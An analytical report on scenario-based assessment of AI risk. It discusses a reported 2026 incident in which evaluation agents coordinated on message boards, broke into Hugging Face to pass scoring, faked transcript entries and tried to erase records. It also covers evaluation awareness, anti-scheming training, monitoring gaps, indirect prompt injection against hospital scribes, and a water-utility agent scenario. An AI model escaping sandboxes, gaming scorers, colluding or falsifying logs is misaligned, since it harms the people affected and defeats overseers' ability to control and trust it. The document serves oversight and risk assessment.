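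| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and responders find that someone has administrator control of it | Takes the store offline, cancels the agents' credentials and blocks the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Restarts the cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | Receives the alert that starts its investigation on 19 July |

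Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. By 27 June, the responders knew most of what a written scenario needs, including a source, a path and a shared service that let the agents help each other. Repairs in early July addressed particular weaknesses in that service. OpenAI's account of the repairs doesn't mention testing whether agents could still pass messages before the evaluations restarted, and the next day they could. A rule to reopen the assessment after one unauthorised internet connection would have applied by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

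OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these parts was new, though the combination may have been rare. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. ExploitGym had already said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of its 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

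The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already worked out the answer and wrongly expected the scorer to reject it if they hadn't found it in the approved way. Removing solutions from the internet would help if the agents were looking for them, but if METR is right, it would help more to remove the impossible tasks or give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

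OpenAI has since separated its research systems more strictly and widened its monitoring. Under its August plan, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. According to California's complaint, an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but responded too slowly, and an unannounced drill of the plan could have revealed this at less risk.

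### Evidence that comes from the system

Assessors of AI agents rely heavily on transcripts, which record what the agents did, and on their chains of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before acting. Few human insiders leave such detailed records. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about breaking the rules, and METR could reconstruct much of the attack from their words.

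The same agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). The faked entries were all small and obvious experiments. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and did not consider human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and could not address the point.

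METR reported in June that none of the 44 incidents in its catalogue involved an agent effectively erasing evidence or disabling a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That finding became less reassuring in July, when many agents tried to erase records of their past actions. None is known to have succeeded, but METR could not rule it out. The safest control is a second record, kept on a system the agents can't reach, that assessors regularly compare with the transcripts. An assessor at the imaginary hospital would want the same kind of second record for the access logs if the network manager were under suspicion.

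Investigators may also depend on AI to read the record. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of words or word fragments, and METR's three investigators had six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to point out that a piece of behaviour was plainly deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

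Outside investigators also see only what the company lets them see. OpenAI set the dates that METR examined and could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response. METR says all important redactions were explained. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, a pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026 goes further by giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. Assessors can at least publish a list of what they requested but didn't receive.

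### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. More generally, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n clean runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

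Even taken at face value, 300 clean runs are consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to one in 100, so a developer that launches 20,000 agents could still expect up to 200 to misbehave. Testers would need 300,000 clean runs to lower that bound to one in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Suppose that it recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining runs tell the testers anything, and the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − a)):

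| Share of tests the agent recognises | Informative runs out of 300 | Upper bound on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| Half | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

In the last row, extra runs achieve nothing. Three million clean results would be as uninformative as 300.

There is evidence that recognising a test (evaluation awareness) changes a model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this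 awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. If a model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in all of them, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in real use.

Those models are now old. In the July transcripts, the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were in an evaluation. They had read about its scoring, planned around it, and broken into a real company to pass. Evaluation awareness can therefore make test behaviour worse as well as better, so an assessor can't correct for it by adding a standard margin.

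Developers can reduce the problem by sampling ordinary work as well as staged tests, and by looking for the conditions that set off the behaviour. Three hundred runs on solvable tasks would have revealed little about how agents behave when given impossible ones. When testers report that they did not see the behaviour, they should say how many runs included a broken tool, an impossible task or a message from another agent.

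The rule of three is safer for checking the work of the people and programs that do the assessing, because the claims they have already written don't change when someone checks them. If investigators pick 60 claims at random from an AI-written analysis, compare each with the original transcript and find no errors, they can put the error rate below 5%.

### Many copies and new versions

The imaginary payroll fraud needed two dishonest people, and most organisations reasonably assume that two employees are unlikely to be dishonest together. That assumption is less safe for copies of one model. Suppose that an agent attempts something forbidden in one run out of 100, and that a second agent has to approve the action. If the second agent approved it one time in 100, independently of the first, the action would go ahead in one run out of 10,000. According to METR, however, more than 90% of the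 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. If the second agent has a 90% chance of approving, the action goes ahead in 90 runs out of 10,000. The approver should therefore be a different model or, for serious actions, a person.

Cooperation also defeats controls that rely on self-interest. Fear of losing a job may deter an employee from fraud, but some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to supply information to the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers among agents with little of their budget left. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this cooperation. The rule of three also requires the 300 runs to be independent, but 300 agents sharing a message board are closer to a single trial.

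A hospital can expect its night staff next month to be much the same as this month. A developer may replace every copy of a model overnight, and small changes in several steps can multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 10,000 agents a week, that one in 1,000 tries to leave its sandbox, that 1% of those succeed, and that staff miss half of the successes:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 a week

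If a new version tries to escape ten times as often and each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, the company would go from two or three undetected escapes a year to five a week, even with the same controls in place.

The change can also happen within one training run. OpenAI found that the research model probed off-limits systems more often during part of its training, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded both behaviours. Repairing the store in July could not remove behaviour the model had already learned.

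An assessment also applies only to the setting in which the model runs. OpenAI found that adding its customer product's instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. A favourable assessment of the product is therefore weak evidence about the same model in a laboratory. For misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend, METR (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing one model on the day of its release. Most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, which supports this argument.

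### Overall ratings and safety frameworks

Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as "low". If the rating refers to a catastrophe, four break-ins by earlier models don't contradict it, just as a hospital can have many small computer faults but a low risk of losing every record. But the single rating covers very different events. An agent that breaks into another company to pass a test and an agent that quietly weakens a safety study would need separate controls and would harm different people.

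Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports divided the overall judgement into pathways, such as an AI system hiding weaknesses in code or running inside the company without permission. This is a large step towards a scenario-level assessment. A reader can check whether any developer's report completes that assessment by picking one pathway and asking the five questions about its scenario, control, test, owner and reopening trigger.

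A short rating can still make clear which event it covers and when it applied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one event, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity separately. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it withstand serious efforts to shut it down, and expected the risk to get worse within months. The report's weakness is that companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

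The ratings are part of safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

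The weak points closely match the same five questions. On controls, most developers described open research problems when they should have listed measures against loss of control. On ownership, the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. On triggers, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words such as "severe" instead of measurable criteria. Many also wrote in their frameworks only that they "may consider" steps as serious as a pause.

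Some of this vagueness is reasonable in a young field where the right measures aren't yet known. But California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good practices but few written commitments would score badly. They took their standard from a framework proposed by colleagues at SaferAI, where most of them worked, and the companies never agreed to that standard. The scores are also dated. Anthropic's 34% describes a policy that the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

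### Probabilities or systems analysis

Researchers disagree about how to assess loss of control, just as engineers disagree about how to assess software-heavy systems. One group would estimate the probability of each step and multiply them, as in an event tree. SaferAI has done this for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, where analysts can draw on a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. Without such estimates, nobody can hold a safety framework to a risk limit.

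Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected this method for loss of control. They argue that there is no accepted list of steps for such an event, that no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and that tests of whether a model would misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers. They instead applied three methods of systems analysis to an invented but realistic company that uses an AI agent to write its software. They based the company on what developers have published.

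Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a plan, produced about 50 findings. The published material mentions the power to pause or restrict a system, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, but doesn't say who is responsible for any of them. It names someone who can expand an agent's use, but nobody who can reduce it. People with these responsibilities may well exist inside the companies, but an outsider can't check.

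An analysis using STPA, Leveson's method, covered the commands that pass between a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe command it identified was a shutdown order given too late, because the alert is slow to arrive or because staff have to follow a procedure first. California's complaint describes much the same failure in its account of 20 September.

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary work can weaken controls when nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways this can happen. Staff may relax several controls at once for the same reasons, such as too many false alarms. A new model may come into use while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers may gradually start using the agent's earlier code as the standard for judging its later code. And reviewers who read the agent's explanation first may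 confirm what it was trying to do without checking what it did.

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic modelling | The step most worth blocking, and whether the risk is within a limit | Paths nobody has thought of, and steps without data |
| STECA | Duties that nobody holds, and missing feedback | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| STPA | Commands that are unsafe or arrive too late | How often this happens |
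| FRAM | Controls that weaken through ordinary use | An agent that deliberately evades them |

The systems study does not rank its findings, so a manager with money for two improvements would not know which to choose. The researchers accept that other analysts would have produced a different list, and they had no operational data to show whether the problems occur in practice. Their diagram also includes only one agent, whereas the most important connection in July ran between agents. An analyst who left that connection off the diagram would have missed it with any method.

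Carlucci and colleagues are right that a probability for a worldwide catastrophe would be mostly guesswork. Their argument is weaker for agents that leave their sandboxes, because developers can now count attempts and successful exits, and measure how many minutes pass before someone stops the run. As with other software-heavy systems, a developer could start with systems analysis and then quantify the steps that recur. It would have to measure those steps again for each new model and should leave the estimate blank where it has no data.

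### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before they continue training a model. A safety case, long used in the nuclear and rail industries, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Under this rule, someone would have had to justify continuing the evaluation on 27 June, whereas the responders had to justify stopping it. Requiring a safety case before further training is also sensible, because the July agents ran on an unreleased model and had learned some of their habits in training.

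As Stelling and colleagues explain, safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on one of three claims: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or the model is unlikely to try. The Hugging Face incident would have been evidence against all three. The agents found weaknesses that nobody had reported, got past the sandbox and the network controls, and continued after writing that their actions were outside their task.

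A safety case can also become another of Clarke's fantasy documents, because the company that writes it wants to continue training the model and much of the evidence comes from the model itself. Two requirements would make that less likely. The developer could pay an outside team to argue against the safety case using the same records, including the runs that the company left out. The safety case could also list the events that would invalidate it, such as a new version of the model, a faked log entry or one unauthorised connection to the internet, and name the person who must stop the training if one occurs.

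## Writing scenarios for an AI system in a hospital or utility

A hospital or utility that buys an AI system has little of the evidence that OpenAI and METR used to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. But it knows what it has connected the system to, so its assessors can start there. They list what the system can do, match each capability with known failures of AI systems, and write a scenario for every combination that could seriously harm someone.

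### Crossing permissions with failures

A permission is anything the system can read, write or trigger, including events that follow automatically from its output. Buyers can easily overlook these events when a supplier describes the product as a writing aid. Assessors should list the permissions from the settings of the system's account and then test the account themselves, because it may allow more than the product needs.

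Suppose the imaginary hospital buys an AI scribe, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for the doctor to sign. The scribe also reads the patient's record and letters from other clinics. Once the doctor signs a note, the hospital's software copies any new dose to the medication list, and the pharmacy dispenses from that list.

Assessors should check every permission against three failures. First, an AI system can fabricate content. Second, it can follow instructions hidden in a document, because it cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from commands it should follow. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, attackers can use this weakness, called indirect prompt injection, to extract personal data. Third, the system can act beyond its task, as agents did in the break-ins of 2026.

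| Permission | Fabricated content | Hidden instructions | Acting beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the conversation, record and letters | Mistakes one drug name for another | Text in a letter makes the scribe ignore an allergy | Opens the records of patients who aren't in the clinic |
| Writes the draft note | Gives a dose the doctor never stated | Copies another patient's details into the note | Adds a diagnosis the doctor never made |
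| Triggers a change to the medication list | Sends the wrong dose to the pharmacy | Adds a drug nobody prescribed | Changes the list before the doctor signs |

The assessors then keep the combinations that could cause harm that managers have defined as unacceptable, and merge those that have the same controls and response. The wrong drug name, the wrong dose and the dispensing error become one scenario, since the doctor and then the pharmacist could stop all three. The added diagnosis needs its own scenario because a pharmacist would have no reason to notice it. Hidden text in a letter is a third scenario, and an unsigned change to the medication list is a fourth. The privacy failures can go into the hospital's data protection assessment.

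### Controls that don't depend on the system's honesty

Assessors can ask whether each control would still work if the scribe made an error and reported that everything was correct. An instruction never to invent a dose fails this test, as do the scribe's own confidence scores and logs.

These controls would pass:

- The record system rejects any change to the medication list that lacks a doctor's signature.
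- The doctor enters each dose on a separate prescribing screen, and the scribe can't write to it.
- The pharmacy's software, from another supplier, blocks doses outside a safe range.
- The hospital keeps the recording, so that an auditor can compare it with the note.

Removing a permission is usually safer than filtering the content it gives access to. If the scribe drafts the medication section without access to outside letters, hidden text in a letter can still distort the patient's history but can't add a drug to that section.

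### What 98% accuracy hides

The supplier reports that 98% of the scribe's notes are accurate. The hospital produces 1,000 notes a day, so about 20 of them contain an error. Most of these errors are harmless, such as a misspelt street name. Suppose, however, that 0.1% of all notes contain a wrong dose, and that doctors catch 80% of those before they sign:

1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 a day, or 73 a year

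Nobody could work out the 73 from the 98% accuracy figure. The supplier could raise the scribe's accuracy to 99% by correcting spelling mistakes, without preventing any wrong doses. A rival scribe could also be 98% accurate and have ten times as many wrong doses.

| Notes with a wrong dose | Share that doctors catch | Wrong doses signed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 73 |
| 0.1% | 50% | About 180 |
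| 0.05% | 50% | About 90 |
| 1% | 80% | 730 |

The third row shows how a better product can leave patients worse off. The supplier has halved the number of wrong doses, but doctors have started to skim because they rarely see an error, and more wrong doses get through than before. A fall in the share that doctors catch from 80% to 60% is enough to cancel the benefit of halving the errors.

A wrong dose in a signed note doesn't always injure someone, since a pharmacist or patient may notice it. A range check would stop a tenfold overdose but would miss many smaller errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which the doctor recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The scribe's note read "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose and well within any safe range.

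### How many errors the notes contain

Published error rates vary widely. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Junior doctors read the physician's lines and then checked the drafts. They found 127 errors, and 31 of the 44 notes (70%) had at least one.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scribe used in clinics at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They had some concern about roughly a third of the notes they rated. They found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan, in 5.3% of the rated notes. The doctors had volunteered for the trial and were judging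 notes of their own consultations, so other doctors might have found more or fewer errors. At 1,000 notes a day, 5.3% would be 53 notes with a serious error before review, so the imaginary hospital's one wrong dose a day is not an extreme assumption, although the 5.3% covers every kind of serious error.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors. Two models from different companies then had to reject every suspected error they reasonably could, and a third settled disagreements. Even so, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. In a sample of 115 notes, one of the models flagged 28% under this strict instruction, but 97% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the supplier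 also explains what it counted as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier that published a score of 90.2% but counts missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* gives a real example of 98% accuracy. In simulated interviews about patients' medicines, a scribe that used video got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Eighteen of these errors concerned the name, strength, form or dosing directions of a drug. In another error, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

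None of the three failures in the hospital's table covers information that the scribe leaves out, yet omissions made up 83% of the errors from one of Biro's scribes and 54% from the other. Biro points out that omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. The largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues found involved allergies and medication lists, often with information missing. The hospital should therefore add a fourth column for omissions. The first entry could be a penicillin allergy that the patient mentions and the scribe leaves out, so that another doctor prescribes penicillin a month later.

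A second AI model could check the notes, but such checkers have trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), the more sensitive of two improved methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. If 18% of the hospital's 1,000 daily notes had an omission, the share that Taylor and colleagues found, the checker would correctly flag about 66 notes a day, wrongly flag about 51 and miss about 114. Checkers were much better at noticing content that a scribe had added or altered, so one might be a useful control for wrong doses. The hospital would first have to set the checker's threshold using its own notes.

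Doctors' own notes contain errors too. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports an evaluation in which clinicians wrote consistently better notes than AI scribes. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but cite a supplier's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. A hospital should estimate errors both with and without the scribe. If its doctors sign 73 wrong doses a year with the scribe and signed 30 a year before they had it, the scribe adds 43 a year.

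### How many errors clinicians catch

The 80% is harder to support than the error rate because Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors a signing doctor would catch. In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. These figures show how much attention varies, but they don't measure how many errors doctors catch, since a doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is correct, or rewrite half of it and still miss the dose error.

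In a 2026 survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average. If the hospital's doctors catch 80% of the wrong doses in the text they check and none in the rest, they catch 56% overall (0.7 × 0.8). That would leave about 160 wrong doses a year, much closer to the weak-review case than to the original 73. But doctors may concentrate on the riskiest passages. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found prescriptions among the content clinicians edited most.

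*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can omit or invent details serious enough to change a patient's treatment. A doctor checking the notes may notice a garbled sentence more easily than a fluent one about something nobody said.

Two experiments give further reason for doubt. In the first, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. These figures can't be applied directly to checking notes, because interpreting an X-ray is harder than comparing a dose with a conversation from ten minutes earlier. In the second, described in *Towards physician-centered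 oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors edited an AI system's notes from simulated consultations, and independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care.

Because this evidence is so indirect, the hospital should measure its own catch rate. At the end of a normal clinic, when doctors are tired, it could give them draft notes of simulated consultations with 30 wrong doses planted in the notes. If they catch 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 90%, which is enough to rule out a catch rate of 50%. The hospital should repeat the exercise later, since doctors may check less as they come to trust the scribe.

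### The test, the stopping condition and the next version

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. The tester first establishes what decision the result will inform, then describes the scenario, picks the ability that matters most in it, and sets a threshold before running the test. A buyer can follow the same order.

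The hospital has to decide whether to let the scribe draft the medication section. It could set the threshold at a wrong dose in fewer than 0.1% of notes. By the rule of three, it would need to check about 3,000 notes and find no wrong doses to be 95% confident that the scribe meets this threshold. That is more than five times as many notes as Fox and colleagues audited, but the hospital produces that many in three days, and the auditors only have to compare the doses with the recordings.

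Once the scribe is in use, auditors could check 500 signed notes a week. If the estimate of 73 a year is right, they should find a wrong dose about once in ten weeks. The clinic should reopen the assessment if they find one. Two in the same week would happen by chance only about once in 200 weeks, so the clinical safety officer should then have to switch off the medication section that day. If the medication list is changed even once without a signature, the clinic should stop using the whole tool. Doctors would then have to type their own notes, which is realistic only if the clinic has planned for slower appointments.

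This audit would be slow to detect a decline in doctors' review. Even if doctors caught only half of the wrong doses, the audit would find just one wrong dose a month on average, so the hospital also needs the planted errors.

Each new version needs a reassessment, but a buyer may not know when the version has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes. A hospital can ask for version numbers and advance notice of changes in the contract. It can also run the same recorded consultations through the scribe every week and look for changes in the notes. The recordings should include difficult cases, such as telephone consultations, for which two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that never took place. They should also include interpreters' mistakes, because in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* one scribe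 carried 11 of 20 scripted mistakes into its notes and another carried 12. Checking need not be expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check all 565 notes.

After a version change, the hospital should also update the permissions table, in case the supplier has added a feature. It should repeat the test with planted errors too, because doctors may read a more polished note less carefully.

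### An agent in a water utility

Suppose that a water utility gives an AI agent access to its maintenance system. The agent reads alarms and contractors' reports, writes work orders, closes completed ones, and can take equipment out of service for repair. Its assessors cross these permissions with the same failures and write this scenario:

> Managers ask the agent to clear overdue work before an inspection. On Saturday night it misreads a contractor's report and closes the repair order for a chlorine pump that is running but still faulty. It then takes the standby pump out of service for an overdue check. The faulty pump stops at 2 a.m. The agent treats the low-chlorine alarm as a duplicate of the order it closed, and nobody else sees the alarm. For six hours, 40,000 people receive water with too little chlorine, and some fall ill.

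A doctor can catch the scribe's errors before they affect anyone, but the agent's errors take effect immediately unless the utility builds in a pause. The utility should require a person's approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as taking a pump out of service. There might be ten of these a day. If the agent takes 500 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, approving all of them would take one employee more than eight hours a day, and the employee would soon stop reading them.

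The agent's speed also matters. If it can act every ten seconds and staff need 30 minutes to cut off its access, it can take 180 actions before they do. A limit of 20 actions an hour would reduce that to ten.

The most important controls are those the agent cannot alter. The maintenance system could block the release of a pump if its partner has had a fault in the past week, whatever the status of the work order. A separate circuit could shut off the supply when chlorine falls too low, and the alarm could go directly to the control room. To protect against instructions hidden in contractors' reports, the utility could use one account to read the reports and another to take equipment out of service, with a person approving anything passed between them.

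The utility can test the agent on a copy of the maintenance system, with contradictory orders, hidden text and impossible deadlines. A good result would be only partial evidence, since the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. The pump rule doesn't have this problem, because it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Staff should also rehearse cutting off the agent's access on a weekend night and time how long it takes. Any attempt to release a pump that the rule protects would be a suitable stopping condition, because it would be a near miss even though the rule prevented the harm.

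### Who can assess what

The developer knows the model and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) knows the work, so neither can complete the scenario alone.

| What the scenario needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| How often the system invents a dose in standard tests, and how the tester counted errors | Developer |
| Which hidden instructions have worked against it | Developer |
| What changed in the latest version | Developer |
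| What the account can reach at this site | Deployer |
| How often tired staff catch an error | Deployer |
| What happens after a signature or a command | Deployer |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Deployer's senior managers |

A developer can't set every threshold, as an example from Gekker and colleagues shows. They consider whether an AI system could help an employee attack critical infrastructure, and suggest that malicious code matters much less if ordinary security software would stop it. A developer can measure what code the model writes, but only the utility knows what software protects its network.

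Suppliers of AI scribes often build their products on another company's model. Such a supplier may not know how the model was trained or how the hospital's wards work. The hospital should ask who will tell it when the underlying model changes.

### What the rules require

In England, suppliers of digital health products must meet the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and organisations that use the products must meet a matching standard, DCB0160. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that these duties apply whether or not the product is a medical device. The supplier provides a clinical safety case, and the hospital prepares its own safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. In the current version of its guidance, published on 29 July 2026, NHS England also tells hospitals to establish the supplier's error rate, audit their notes regularly and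 collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

This comes close to requiring a scenario, but the guidance's example hazards are as broad as "missing critical information". A hospital could copy that phrase into its hazard log and rate it "medium" without ever estimating how many wrong doses its doctors sign.

Medical-device rules don't fill the gap. In 2025, NHS England required suppliers on its planned register of scribes to hold Class 1 medical device accreditation. But according to Fox and colleagues, the British regulator's current guidance does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. That position depends on the review, which is the least certain part of the hospital's estimate. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a 2026 commentary, warns against confusing a clinician's formal responsibility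 with effective oversight.

Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment, or that automate clinical actions, are still medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*. Their manufacturers must monitor them in use and report serious incidents. An update that adds dose suggestions could therefore change a scribe's legal status. Australia similarly treats scribes as medical devices if they produce diagnoses or recommendations that the clinician did not state. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still a discussion paper in August 2026.

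The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Developers must then identify and reduce foreseeable risks, while deployers must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

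A scribe that only drafts notes will probably fall outside these duties. The utility's agent may too, if its supplier sells it as a scheduling tool, even though it can switch off a chlorine pump. In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services, including large water companies, to manage risks to the computer systems they depend on. An operator can treat "AI failure" as a single risk unless its regulator asks for more detail.

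Buyers can close much of this gap through the contract. Before it pays for the scribe, the hospital can require the supplier to provide its count of wrong doses, explain how it made that count, and help write the scenario. The hospital should add the rate at which it catches these errors and name the person who can switch the scribe off.
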